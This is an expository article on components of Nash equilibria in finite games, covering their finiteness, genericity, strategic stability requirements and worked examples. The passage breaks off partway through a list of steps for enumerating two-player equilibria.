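# Components of Nash equilibria in finite games: how they are defined, found, counted and tested for strategic stability

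## What a game's equilibrium set looks like and what a component is

In a finite game, several players each choose from a finite list of options, and the combination of their choices determines what each of them receives. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by deviating alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one if players may randomise. Many games have several equilibria and some have infinitely many, but the equilibria of any one finite game form only finitely many connected pieces, called components.

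Components matter mainly for choosing among equilibria. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986) that sets of equilibria, rather than single equilibria, should be tested for whether they survive small changes in the game, because in many games no single equilibrium passes. Most later work on strategic stability starts from the components of the equilibrium set.

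### Games, strategies and equilibria

A game in strategic form, also called normal form, has players 1 to N, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of pure strategies. For example, if a two-player game gives one player three pure strategies and the other two, it has six combinations and twelve payoffs.

A mixed strategy σᵢ of player i gives each of that player's pure strategies a probability. The probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the mixed strategies of a player with two pure strategies form a line segment, and those of a player with three form a triangle. A profile σ lists one mixed strategy for each player. Players randomise independently, and player i's expected payoff is

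uᵢ(σ) = Σ uᵢ(s) · σ₁(s₁) · … · σ_N(s_N),

where the sum runs over all combinations s of pure strategies. This is a polynomial in the probabilities. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, it is linear in player i's own.

A strategy of player i is a best reply to the other players' strategies if no other strategy of player i earns more against them. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy is a best reply to the others. Payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities, so if no pure strategy earns more, no mixture of them does either.

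The definition translates into finitely many polynomial conditions. Datta, in *Finding All Nash Equilibria of a Finite Game Using Polynomial Algebra*, adds one extra unknown vᵢⱼ for each pure strategy j of each player i. It stands for the amount by which strategy j falls short of the player's equilibrium payoff. Writing σᵢⱼ for the probability of strategy j, the conditions are:

- for each player i, the payoff from pure strategy j plus the shortfall vᵢⱼ comes to the same number for every j;
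- σᵢⱼ · vᵢⱼ = 0 for every i and j;
- the probabilities of each player sum to 1;
- every σᵢⱼ and every vᵢⱼ is nonnegative.

The second condition means that a player can give positive probability only to strategies with no shortfall, since a product is zero only if one of its factors is. Datta proves that this condition must hold in equilibrium by supposing that the player drops strategy j and scales up the others in proportion. The player then gains σᵢⱼvᵢⱼ/(1 − σᵢⱼ), which cannot be positive in equilibrium. Conversely, any numbers that satisfy all four conditions give an equilibrium. At least one strategy of each player has positive probability and hence zero shortfall, so the common number in the first condition is what the player actually earns, and no pure strategy pays more. A game with K pure strategies across all players gives 2K equations in 2K unknowns, together with the inequalities.

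### The entry game

Lucas Pahl and Carlos Pimienta use a small game that shows most of what can happen. Player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 2, or enter and play a coordination game with player 2. In the coordination game, both players want to match but disagree about which match is better. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| L | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
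| R | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Write x(Out), x(L), x(R) for player 1's probabilities and y(ℓ), y(r) for player 2's. Let v and w be the shortfalls of player 1 and player 2. With five pure strategies, the system has ten equations. Two of them compare player 1's strategies with Out, and one compares player 2's strategies with each other:

3y(ℓ) + v(L) = 2 + v(Out)

y(r) + v(R) = 2 + v(Out)

2x(Out) + x(L) + w(ℓ) = 2x(Out) + 3x(R) + w(r)

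The second equation gives v(R) = 2 + v(Out) − y(r), which is at least 1 because y(r) cannot exceed 1. The shortfall of R is therefore positive, so x(R) = 0. In terms of payoffs, player 1 does not play R because it yields at most 1, while Out always yields 2.

With R gone, the third equation reduces to w(r) = w(ℓ) + x(L), and two cases remain.

If x(L) is positive, then w(r) is positive, so player 2 never plays r and y(ℓ) = 1. Player 1 uses L, so v(L) = 0, and the first equation becomes 3 = 2 + v(Out). Staying out pays 1 less than L, so player 1 never does it. The only equilibrium in this case is (L, ℓ).

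If x(L) = 0, player 1 stays out for certain. Player 2 then receives 2 from either strategy, so any mixture is a best reply. Player 1's condition must still hold. Since v(Out) = 0, v(L) = 2 − 3y(ℓ), which is nonnegative exactly when y(ℓ) ≤ 2/3. Every profile in which player 1 plays Out and player 2 plays r with probability at least 1/3 is therefore an equilibrium.

The equilibrium set thus consists of one isolated point and one line segment. At the end of the segment where r has probability 1/3, player 1 is indifferent between staying out and entering with L. At the other end, player 2 plays r with probability 1.

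### Connected sets and components

A set is disconnected if it can be split into two nonempty parts, neither of which contains a limit of points of the other. Otherwise it is connected. Any convex set, such as a line segment, is connected. A component of a set is a connected subset that is not part of any larger connected subset. Every point of the set belongs to exactly one component.

In the entry game, the segment is connected, and adding the point (L, ℓ) to it gives a disconnected set. The components are therefore the segment and the point.

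It is not obvious that every game has only finitely many components. The equilibrium set is closed and bounded, because the set of strategy profiles is closed and bounded and the equilibrium conditions are all equations or weak inequalities between continuous functions. But a closed and bounded set can have infinitely many components. One example is the set of numbers 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each number is a component by itself, and the component {0} has others arbitrarily close to it.

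A finite game's equilibrium set is defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, which makes it semialgebraic. Every semialgebraic set has finitely many components, and Pahl (2023) derives the finiteness for equilibria directly from this fact in *Polytope-Form Games and Index/Degree Theories for Extensive-Form Games*.

In one dimension, this follows because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d real roots. The roots of finitely many polynomials therefore cut the line into finitely many points and open intervals, and no polynomial changes sign on any of these pieces. The set is a union of some of them. Michel Coste's lecture notes, *An Introduction to Semialgebraic Geometry*, extend the argument to any number of dimensions by removing one variable at a time. The space of the remaining variables splits into finitely many regions. Over each region, the number and order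 of the roots in the removed variable stay the same, and the graphs of these roots and the bands between them lie above the region. Repeating this yields a finite list of cells, each a continuously deformed copy of an open cube of some dimension, where a cube of dimension zero is a point.

Every cell is connected, so the components depend only on which cells are adjacent. Two cells are adjacent if one contains limit points of the other, and they belong to the same group if a chain of adjacent cells links them. Each group forms a component, so there are at most as many components as cells. The equilibrium set of the entry game needs four cells: the point (L, ℓ), the two endpoints of the segment, and the open segment between them. The open segment is adjacent to both endpoints and no cell is adjacent to (L, ℓ), so the set has two components.

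The cell construction is also an algorithm that can produce a point in every component of a semialgebraic set. But its complexity is doubly exponential in the number of variables, so it has very limited practical use, according to *An Introduction to Semialgebraic Geometry*.

Kohlberg and Mertens proved that the number of components is finite by using a stronger theorem, which they took from the algebraic geometer Bartel van der Waerden. The theorem is that a closed and bounded semialgebraic set can be triangulated, meaning that it is a continuous one-to-one image of a finite collection of points, segments, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, joined along common faces. Van der Waerden first considered the question for algebraic sets in 1929, according to the history in *A triangulation of semi-algebraic sets concerning an analytical condition for shortest-length curves* (2020).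 Hironaka proved the theorem for all semialgebraic sets in 1975, starting from a 1964 paper by Łojasiewicz.

The same reasoning applies to perfect and sequential equilibrium, two refinements (stricter versions) of Nash equilibrium. *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium an extension* recalls that Blume and Zame (1994) used the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, a theorem of logic, to show that the sets of these equilibria are also semialgebraic. These sets therefore have finitely many components as well.

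### What follows from finiteness

Three properties of components follow, and nearly every later argument about them uses at least one.

The equilibrium set is closed and bounded, and a component of any set is closed within that set, so each component of the equilibrium set is closed. If a sequence of equilibria in one component converges, its limit is therefore an equilibrium in the same component.

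Any two components lie a positive distance apart, because they are disjoint, closed and bounded sets. There are finitely many pairs of components, so a single positive number is a lower bound for all these distances. In the entry game, using ordinary distance between lists of probabilities, the point of the segment nearest to (L, ℓ) is the end where player 2 plays r with probability 1/3, at a distance of √20/3, or about 1.49. This gap lets one draw a neighbourhood around a component that contains no equilibrium from any other component. One can then ask whether, when the payoffs change slightly, the new game has an equilibrium inside that neighbourhood.

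Components are also path-connected, meaning that a continuous path of equilibria joins any two equilibria in the same component. Not every connected set is path-connected. The standard counterexample is the curve y = sin(1/x) for positive x, together with the vertical segment from −1 to 1 at x = 0. This set is connected because the curve comes arbitrarily close to the segment, but the curve oscillates infinitely often as it approaches, so no path joins the two. A connected set with a finite triangulation is always path-connected, because a path can move between its segments and triangles through shared corners and edges.

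### Generic games

For most payoffs, every component is a single point, so none of these tools are needed. Harsanyi proved in 1973 that a strategic-form game with generic payoffs has a finite and odd number of equilibria, a result Datta cites in *Universality of Nash Equilibria*. Payoffs are generic here if they lie outside an exceptional set of lower dimension than the space of all payoffs. Pahl describes the generic games as an open and dense set, which means that a small enough change to a generic game leaves it generic, and that any other game can be made generic by an arbitrarily small change.

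The result comes from counting equations and unknowns. Suppose that each player i gives positive probability to exactly kᵢ pure strategies. These probabilities sum to 1, so kᵢ − 1 of them are free. Player i must also be indifferent among the kᵢ strategies, which gives kᵢ − 1 equations. The system for all players therefore has as many equations as unknowns, and such a system ordinarily has isolated solutions.

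The segment in the entry game is an exception to this count because two payoffs happen to be equal. Player 1 uses one strategy and player 2 uses two, so there is one unknown, y(r), and one equation, which requires player 2 to be indifferent between ℓ and r when player 1 stays out. The equation is 2 = 2, which does not contain y(r) and so cannot determine it.

Turning the count into a proof requires showing that such coincidences are rare, which follows quickly from a theorem of Kohlberg and Mertens. They proved that, for games of a given size, the set of all pairs consisting of a game and one of its equilibria is homeomorphic to the space of payoffs, and therefore has the same dimension. Suppose that games with a continuum of equilibria filled a region of full dimension. Each game in the region would contribute at least a curve of pairs, so the pairs above the region would form a set with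 at least one dimension more than the space of payoffs, which contradicts the theorem. The equilibrium set therefore has dimension zero for all games outside a set of lower dimension, and it is finite for those games because a semialgebraic set of dimension zero is finite.

A small payoff perturbation breaks the tie in the entry game. Suppose player 2 receives 2 + δ instead of 2 when player 1 stays out and player 2 plays r, with δ small and positive. The game now has three equilibria: (L, ℓ), (Out, r), and a mixed one in which player 1 plays L with probability δ/(1 + δ) and Out otherwise, while player 2 plays r with probability 1/3. The last two lie on or close to the old segment. If the extra δ goes to ℓ instead, ℓ strictly dominates r for player 2, so player 1 plays L and (L, ℓ) is the only equilibrium. Both perturbed games have a finite and odd number of equilibria, as Harsanyi's theorem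 requires. The first has two equilibria near the segment and the second has none, which fits with the segment's index of 0. The point (L, ℓ) has index +1.

Theorists devised perfect, proper and stable equilibrium to discard implausible equilibria, but Du (2026) observes in *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* that these concepts rule out no equilibria in generic strategic-form games. If these were the only games of interest, there would be little more to study about components.

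### Why game trees are different

Many games that economists analyse have a sequence of moves and are naturally described by a tree (the extensive form) with payoffs at its endpoints. Such a game also has a strategic form, in which a pure strategy is a complete plan that gives an action for every situation where the player might have to move.

This translation forces some payoffs to be equal, because two combinations of plans that lead to the same ending give the same payoffs, whatever the numbers at the endings. The entry game has five endings, one after Out and four after entry, so its tree has ten payoff numbers, while its strategic form has twelve. The two cells in the Out row come from the same ending, so each player's payoff must be the same in both. The strategic forms that this tree can produce therefore make up a ten-dimensional subspace of a twelve-dimensional space. Small changes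 to the ten numbers alter the length of the segment but never break player 2's tie.

The gap widens quickly in larger trees. If player 1 chooses between two moves and player 2 sees the choice before picking one of two responses, player 2 has four plans, because a plan must name a response to each move. The eight combinations of plans lead to four endings, so half of the sixteen payoff numbers in the strategic form repeat others. Pahl notes that the number of pure strategies can grow exponentially with the number of endings. A tree yields a generic strategic form only if different combinations of plans always lead to different endings, as they do when every player moves once and nobody observes anything.

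Continua of equilibria come from the parts of a tree that play does not reach. A player who would move there can change plans without losing anything, because the plan is never carried out. The profile remains an equilibrium as long as the new plan does not give another player a reason to move play there. In the entry game, player 2 can lower the probability of r from 1 to 1/3 without making entry attractive, and this range of probabilities gives the whole segment of equilibria. Pahl calls continua particularly prevalent in extensive-form games, and they are the ordinary case in trees with unreached moves.

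The equilibria in such a continuum often differ only in what players would have done at points in the game that play never reaches. In every equilibrium in the segment, player 1 stays out and both players receive 2. For generic payoffs at the endings of a game tree, any two equilibria in the same component lead to the same endings with the same probabilities.

### Equivalent games

If the tree for the entry game has player 1 first decide whether to enter and then, after entering, choose between L and R, a complete plan must specify both choices. Player 1 then has two plans for staying out, "Out, and L if I had entered" and "Out, and R if I had entered". No player's payoff depends on which of the two player 1 picks, and the table above lists them as one.

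A duplicate strategy is a pure strategy that gives every player the same payoffs as some other pure or mixed strategy of the same player, whatever the others do. Deleting duplicates until none remain produces the reduced strategic form, and two games are equivalent if they have the same reduced form. For example, a row M added to the entry game with payoffs (2.5, 1.5) against ℓ and (1, 1) against r would be a duplicate, because it gives both players the same payoffs as player 1 playing Out and L with probability 1/2 each.

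Duplicating a strategy can change the shape of the equilibrium set. With two copies of Out, player 1 can divide the probability between them in any proportion, and the segment becomes a rectangle. The equilibrium (L, ℓ) remains a single point, and there are still two components.

Adding a duplicate strategy to a game never changes its number of components. Let G′ be the game G with an added strategy t that duplicates some strategy τ of player i, where τ may be mixed. We translate a profile of G′ into a profile of G by redistributing the probability player i puts on t over the original strategies in the proportions of τ. This leaves every player's payoff unchanged. Every deviation in G′ also translates into a deviation in G with the same payoffs, and every deviation in G is still available in G′. A profile is therefore an equilibrium of G′ exactly when its translation is an equilibrium of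 G.

Take a component C of G and consider all profiles of G′ whose translation lies in C. This set includes each profile's translation, viewed as a profile of G′ in which t has probability zero. Because translation is linear, every profile on the straight line from a profile to its translation has the same translation, so it is an equilibrium too. Every profile that translates into C is therefore linked to C by a path of equilibria, and since C is path-connected, these profiles form one connected set. Profiles that translate into different components of G cannot belong to the same connected set of equilibria in G′, because translation is continuous and so maps connected sets to connected sets. The components of G and G′ therefore match one to one. Repeating the argument for each duplicate extends the match to any two equivalent games.

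Equivalent games differ in how many ways they can be perturbed. The entry game has twelve payoffs with one copy of Out and sixteen with two, and a perturbation of the larger game can give the two copies slightly different payoffs. Pahl points out that it is therefore not clear in advance whether a set of equilibria that withstands every small perturbation of the smaller game also withstands every small perturbation of the larger one.

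## Why stability is asked of a component and not of a single equilibrium

Until the 1980s, game theorists proposed refinements of Nash equilibrium one at a time, each to capture a particular line of reasoning. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, credit Kohlberg and Mertens with the more methodical approach of listing the properties a good solution should have and then looking for a concept that has them all. A concept that selects connected sets of equilibria can have all the listed properties, but one that selects single equilibria cannot. Every connected set of equilibria lies inside one component.

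### What a solution has to satisfy

A solution concept assigns to every finite game one or more nonempty sets of equilibria, and each of these sets is a solution of the game. Older refinements such as perfect equilibrium fit this description, with one equilibrium in each set. Kohlberg and Mertens want a solution concept to have six properties:

- Existence: every game has at least one solution.
- Connectedness: every solution is a connected set.
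- Backward induction: every solution of a game tree contains an equilibrium in which players would choose rationally at every point of the tree, including points that play does not reach.
- Invariance: equivalent games have the same solutions, once duplicate strategies are translated into the strategies they duplicate.
- Admissibility: no equilibrium in a solution uses a weakly dominated strategy, which is one that never does better than some other strategy of the same player and sometimes does worse.
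- Iterated dominance: if one deletes a weakly dominated strategy, every solution of the original game contains a solution of the smaller game.

Requiring every game to have a solution guards against a list of stability requirements that contradict each other. Van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium* that if some games had no solution, a set of equilibria that passed every other test might still not be self-enforcing.

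Invariance is the most disputed requirement. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, defend it by imagining a player who must choose a complete plan before the game starts. That player can consider in advance everything that would matter during play, and has the same incentives at both times. Listing a mixture of existing strategies as an additional pure strategy also changes nothing, since the player could already randomise. Reinhard Selten, who introduced the modern treatment of backward induction, held that the strategic form leaves out information that matters.

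The formal version of backward induction used most often below is sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson defined in 1982. It specifies each player's beliefs about earlier moves at every point where the player might have to choose, and it requires every choice to be optimal given those beliefs. The beliefs must also be limits of the beliefs that arise when players make every move with positive probability.

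Selten's own version, perfect equilibrium of the tree, can conflict with admissibility. Hillas and Kohlberg describe a game by Mertens in which two players vote on which of them should make a decision. Both players get 10 from the right decision. A wrong decision gives 0 to the player who made it and 1 to the other. If both vote for the same person, that person decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision follows automatically, and if each votes for themselves, a coin toss picks the decider. In the only admissible equilibrium, both players vote for themselves and would decide correctly. In a perfect equilibrium of the tree, however, players allow for their own future mistakes as well as each other's. At least one player is no less likely to make a mistake than the other, and that player does better to vote for the other. Mertens (1995), in *Two examples of strategic equilibrium*,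 argues that quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for other people's mistakes but not for their own later ones, may be the better concept.

### What the requirements achieve in the entry game

The entry game from the previous section has two components, the point (L, ℓ) and a segment in which player 1 stays out. Out gives player 1 more than R whatever player 2 does, so we can delete R. With R gone, ℓ is never worse for player 2 than r and is better against L, so we can delete r. Player 1 then gets 3 from L and 2 from Out, so we can delete Out, which leaves only (L, ℓ). By iterated dominance, every solution must contain (L, ℓ). Since (L, ℓ) is isolated and solutions are connected, the only solution is (L, ℓ) by itself. Without connectedness, the union of both components could also qualify, and we could not predict from it whether player 1 enters.

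The argument captures forward induction. If player 2 sees player 1 enter, player 2 can infer that player 1 plans to play L, because R is worse for player 1 than staying out.

Invariance and backward induction lead to the same answer without deleting anything. We can add a strategy m that plays Out with probability 3/4 and L with probability 1/4. It pays (2.25, 1.75) against ℓ and (1.5, 1.5) against r. The enlarged game has a tree in which player 1 first chooses between Out and continuing, then chooses among L, R and m while player 2 chooses between ℓ and r. After player 1 continues, m always pays player 1 more than R. Player 2 prefers ℓ against both L and m, and player 1's best reply to ℓ is L. Backward induction therefore leaves only (L, ℓ), whereas in the original tree it also allows player 1 to stay out, expecting (R, r). Van Damme uses the same construction for a nearly identical game,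 and Hillas and Kohlberg report that in every example they examined, invariance and backward induction together gave the results of forward induction.

### Equivalent trees with different backward-induction equilibria

The same combination rules out single equilibria as solutions. Kohlberg and Mertens show this with a family of trees that all have the following reduced strategic form:

| | ℓ | r |
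|---|---|---|
| Out | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| M | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |
| B | −2, 2 | 2, −2 |

If player 2 plays ℓ with probability y, M gives player 1 an expected payoff of 4y − 2 and B gives 2 − 4y. Neither exceeds 1, the payoff from staying out, when y is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every profile in which player 1 stays out and y lies in this range is an equilibrium. There are no other equilibria, because the game is zero-sum and player 1 can guarantee 1 only by staying out for certain.

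Each tree in the family has a parameter α between 0 and 1. Player 1 first chooses whether to stay out or enter, and after entering chooses M, B or a third option Y. If player 1 chooses Y, a chance move ends the game with probability α and gives the same payoffs as Out. Otherwise the game continues as if player 1 had chosen M. Player 2 then chooses between ℓ and r without knowing what player 1 chose. Y has the same payoffs as a mixture that plays Out with probability α and M with probability 1 − α, so it is a duplicate strategy, and deleting it gives the table above for every α.

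Backward induction requires the players to be in equilibrium after entry. What follows entry is again a zero-sum game, so player 2 chooses y to minimise the most that player 1 can earn. Y pays α + (1 − α)(4y − 2), which rises with y, and B pays 2 − 4y, which falls. Player 1's best payoff is lowest where the two are equal:

2 − 4y = α + (1 − α)(4y − 2), so y = (4 − 3α)/(8 − 4α).

At this value of y, B and Y both give player 1 a payoff of α/(2 − α), which is less than 1, and M gives a negative payoff. Player 1 therefore stays out, and the tree has a unique sequential equilibrium. As α rises from 0 towards 1, y falls from 1/2 towards 1/4.

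By invariance, all these trees have the same solutions. By backward induction, every solution contains the sequential equilibrium of each tree. Every solution therefore contains all equilibria with y between 1/4 and 1/2. If Y instead mixes Out with B, the same calculation gives the equilibria with y between 1/2 and 3/4. A closed solution must therefore be the whole component. Van Damme uses the same method on a similar game to trace out both halves of the equilibrium set, and concludes that all its equilibria belong to the solution.

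Jansen, Jurg and Borm proved in 1994 that the sets Kohlberg and Mertens themselves called stable are always finite in two-player games, a result that Hillas, Vermeulen and Jansen (1996) discuss in *On the Finiteness of Stable Sets*. A finite set cannot contain the interval, so this definition of stability does not satisfy the requirements that motivated it.

### Two dominated strategies that point in opposite directions

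One can reach the same conclusion without game trees or duplicate strategies. Kohlberg and Mertens give this example:

| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| M | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

T gives player 1 a higher payoff than M or B against either column, so player 1 plays T in every equilibrium. Player 2 then gets 2 from either strategy, so every mixture of ℓ and r gives an equilibrium.

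If we delete B, player 2 gets the same payoff from ℓ and r against T but does better with ℓ against M, so admissibility leaves only (T, ℓ), with payoffs (3, 2). If we delete M instead, player 2 does better with r against B, so admissibility leaves only (T, r), with payoffs (2, 2). Iterated dominance requires a solution of the full game to contain a solution of each smaller game, so it must contain both (T, ℓ) and (T, r). Connectedness requires it to contain everything between them as well, which is again the entire component.

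Hillas and Kohlberg trace the problem to a conflict between the reasons for admissibility and the reasons for iterated dominance. Admissibility assumes that strategies with probability zero still matter, at least for breaking ties. In this game, only M and B give player 2 a reason to prefer one column to the other. Iterated dominance treats some strategies with probability zero as irrelevant. A set of equilibria can satisfy both requirements because it does not have to break the tie.

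### Deleting a strategy that nobody would use

A dominated strategy is a poor choice whatever the other players do. A strategy can also be a poor choice only relative to a particular solution, because it is not a best reply to any equilibrium in that solution. Kohlberg and Mertens hold that these strategies should be irrelevant too, meaning that the solution should still contain a solution of the game that remains after they are deleted. This is another form of forward induction, because it assumes that players who see an unexpected move will not attribute it to such a strategy.

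Van Damme shows what this implies in a game where two players alternate in choosing whether to take money from a table or leave it. Player 1 can take $1, which ends the game. If player 1 leaves it, the sum doubles and player 2 can take $2. If player 2 also leaves it, player 1 can take $4. If player 1 leaves that too, each player receives $3.

| | take | leave |
|---|---|---|
| Take at once | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
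| Leave, then take | 0, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Leave, then leave | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |

At the last move, player 1 would take the $4, so player 2 would take the $2 the move before, and player 1 therefore takes the $1 at once. This is the only backward-induction equilibrium. If player 2 would take the $2, "Leave, then take" earns player 1 nothing, less than the $1 from taking at once.

Suppose the solution consisted of this equilibrium alone. We could then delete "Leave, then take". In the smaller game, player 2 does at least as well by leaving as by taking, and does strictly better if player 1 leaves. Admissibility therefore requires player 2 to leave, and player 1's best reply is "Leave, then leave", which gives payoffs (3, 3). This profile is not an equilibrium of the original game, because player 1 would rather take the $4. The solution therefore cannot contain it, and the requirement fails.

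To satisfy the requirement, the solution must include an equilibrium to which "Leave, then take" is a best reply, so that we can no longer delete that strategy. If player 2 leaves with probability q, "Leave, then take" pays 4q. Player 1 takes the dollar in equilibrium only if 4q is at most 1, so q can be anything from 0 to 1/4, and "Leave, then take" is a best reply only at q = 1/4. The solution must contain both q = 0 and q = 1/4, and hence the whole component.

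According to van Damme, the set has to be this large because it allows for irrational play. Player 1 has no rational reason to leave the first dollar. If player 1 leaves it anyway, player 2 may doubt that player 1 will behave rationally at the end, and player 1 cannot be certain that player 2 still expects rational behavior.

### What a set of equilibria might mean

One can avoid sets of equilibria by dropping some of the requirements and keeping a weaker concept that picks single equilibria, such as Nash equilibrium or perfect equilibrium of the strategic form. Someone who shares Selten's view of invariance can accept a different value of y for each α, because on that view the trees are different games. Hillas and Kohlberg consider this response and reject it. They think the mistake is to insist on a single equilibrium.

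They start by reading a mixed strategy as what the other players expect, rather than as deliberate randomisation. They give a game in which player 1 can stay out, which pays (3, 3). If player 1 enters, player 2 can choose ℓ, which pays (4, 1), or r, which lets player 1 choose between (0, 0) and (2, 2). Player 1 would choose (2, 2), so by backward induction player 2 would choose r and player 1 stays out.

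Once the theory implies that a rational player 1 stays out, it gives little guidance on what player 2 should think if player 1 enters. If player 2 expects a rational choice at the end, r is better. If player 2 takes entry as evidence of irrationality and expects (0, 0), ℓ is better. Player 1's decision to stay out shows only that player 1 thinks ℓ has a probability of at most 1/2, since otherwise entry would give an expected payoff above 3. Hillas and Kohlberg propose as the solution the whole set of equilibria in which player 1 stays out and player 2 plays ℓ with probability at most 1/2.

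They call this argument suggestive at best, and they see real problems with it when there are more than two players. One could add a third player who affects nobody else's payoff but whose best choice depends on what player 2 would do. That choice then varies across the set, and they know of no formal way to express what the set now represents.

### One outcome per component in generic trees

The main drawback of using sets is that they give a less precise prediction. For most game trees, however, the equilibria in a component differ only in what players would do at points that play never reaches.

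The outcome of an equilibrium is the probability with which play reaches each ending of the game tree. Kreps and Wilson proved in 1982 that a tree with generic payoffs at its endings has only finitely many equilibrium outcomes, even if it has infinitely many equilibria. The result assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games* (2024) also cites a 2001 proof of the result by Govindan and Wilson.

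Counting equations and unknowns as in the previous section, but only for the part of the tree that play reaches, shows roughly why. Each point where a player randomises adds as many indifference equations as free probabilities, and the expected payoff from each action used there depends only on choices at other points that play reaches. With generic payoffs, the equations therefore leave finitely many possibilities for play on the path. Choices off the path appear only in inequalities, such as y(ℓ) ≤ 2/3 in the entry game, so they can still vary.

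It takes two more steps to show that all equilibria in a component have the same outcome:

1. The probability of reaching an ending is a polynomial in the players' strategies, so the outcome varies continuously with the equilibrium.
2. A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. The outcomes of a component therefore form a connected subset of a finite set, and such a subset has only one member.

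All equilibria in a component have the same outcome. Only finitely many outcomes are possible, so the outcome could change along a path of equilibria inside the component only by jumping from one to another, and continuity rules this out. Each player's expected payoff is also the same throughout the component, because the outcome determines the payoffs.

Replacing an equilibrium by its component therefore loses only information about points that play does not reach. In the game with money on the table, every equilibrium has player 1 take the first dollar, and the component leaves open only how player 2 would have responded otherwise. *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* calls the move away from single equilibria "relatively minor" in its abstract, because the sets reduce to points in all generic games. That is true of generic strategic forms, but in generic trees the sets often contain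 more than one point, though each set still gives a single outcome.

Govindan and Wilson define a solution to be connected because one that contained equilibria from several components could not select among outcomes. Components are also useful in practice because at least one of them survives every small payoff perturbation.

### Why a whole component can be too much

A component can include inadmissible equilibria. Suppose player 1 gets 2 from staying out and at most 1 from entering. After entry, player 2 gets 1 from ℓ and 0 from r, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 stays out in every equilibrium, and any mixture of ℓ and r by player 2 gives an equilibrium, so the component is a segment. But r is weakly dominated, so only the endpoint where player 2 plays ℓ is admissible. Van Damme makes this point by changing one of his own examples in a similar way. If ℓ is strictly better after entry,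 he would recommend it to player 2 even though entry is irrational, and he concludes that taking whole components as solutions might be too coarse.

In this game the extra equilibria do no harm to the prediction that player 1 stays out. They can matter more when admissibility splits a component into separate pieces. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss an example by van Damme in which player 1 can stay out or enter and play U or D:

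| | ℓ | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| U | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

Let y(c) be the probability that player 2 plays c. U gives player 1 an expected payoff of 3 − 3y(c) and D gives 3y(c), so player 1 is willing to stay out exactly when y(c) is between 1/3 and 2/3. Player 2 can divide the remaining probability between ℓ and r in any way, so the equilibria in which player 1 stays out form a four-sided region.

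Most of this region is inadmissible. An equal mixture of ℓ and r gives player 2 a payoff of 1.5 against either U or D, while c gives 2, and ℓ, c and r all give 2 against Out. Any strategy that uses both ℓ and r is therefore weakly dominated, since player 2 could move equal amounts of probability from each of them to c. Only two opposite sides of the region remain, one where player 2 mixes ℓ and c and one where player 2 mixes c and r.

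Each side is stable on its own in Mertens's sense. The component as a whole has index 0, because the game's other equilibrium, (U, ℓ), has index +1 and the indices of a game sum to +1. Hillas and Kohlberg suspect that a suitable definition would give the two sides indices of +1 and −1, which cancel in the component as a whole. They see "something unwarranted" in rejecting an outcome for this reason. Van Damme would reject the outcome for a different reason. He holds that if player 1 enters, player 2 should expect U, since (U, ℓ) is the only equilibrium after entry that gives player 1 a higher payoff than staying out.

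The guarantee of a single outcome also fails for trees whose payoffs are not generic. The game with T, M and B is the simplest case. Player 2 gets 2 from both ℓ and r when player 1 plays T, and player 1's payoff varies from 2 to 3 within the only component.

Even a tree in which players move one at a time and observe every earlier move can have this problem. Mertens constructed one with a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that play is in equilibrium from every point of the tree onwards, and a unique stable set that contains several outcomes. Its strategic form is as follows:

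| | a | ℓ | r | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| M | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −2, −1 | −2, −1 |
| B | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −3, 0 |

In the original tree, player 1 can end the game immediately with T. If player 1 continues, player 2 can end it with a or ℓ, or let it continue. The subgame-perfect equilibrium is (T, r), so the game ends at player 1's first move. Hillas and Kohlberg then add two duplicate strategies. One is a mixture of T with probability 0.9 and M with probability 0.1. The other is a mixture of ℓ with probability 0.86, a with 0.1 and d with 0.04.

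The enlarged game has a tree in which player 2 moves first and can end the game with ℓ. If player 2 does not, player 1 can end it with T. If neither ends it, both choose simultaneously from their remaining strategies. This simultaneous game has a unique equilibrium, in which player 1 plays M and player 2 plays the new mixture. Player 1's payoff there is 0.02, so player 1 would not choose T. Player 2's payoff is −0.14, so player 2 ends the game with ℓ. The subgame-perfect equilibrium is now (M, ℓ). A solution that satisfies invariance and backward induction must therefore contain both (T, r) and (M, ℓ). Both give payoffs of (0, 0), but they lead to different endings of the original tree.

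Govindan and Wilson prefer stable sets to whole components because they regard admissibility as fundamental and components can violate it. But choosing a smaller set requires a rule for which equilibria belong together. Kohlberg and Mertens wanted each solution to consist of equilibria that are equivalent in some sense, but said connectedness was the only general property of equivalent equilibria they could name. Ten years later, Hillas and Kohlberg still thought some form of connectedness seemed necessary, but could say little more without a better understanding of what it means for a set of equilibria to be a solution.

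## Finding every component of a two-player game

To judge a component, one first has to know which components the game has. For two-player games, a finite procedure lists them all. It works because a player's expected payoff from each pure strategy is linear in the other player's probabilities. The equilibrium set is therefore a finite union of polytopes (bounded regions with flat sides), and a list of their corners describes it completely. The procedure has five steps, all of which appear in the exposition by von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*:

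1. Represent each player's mixed strategies by a polytope whose sides have labels.
2. List the corners, or vertices, of both polytopes and the labels of each vertex.
3. Find all pairs of vertices, one from each polytope, that together have every label. These pairs are the extreme equilibria.
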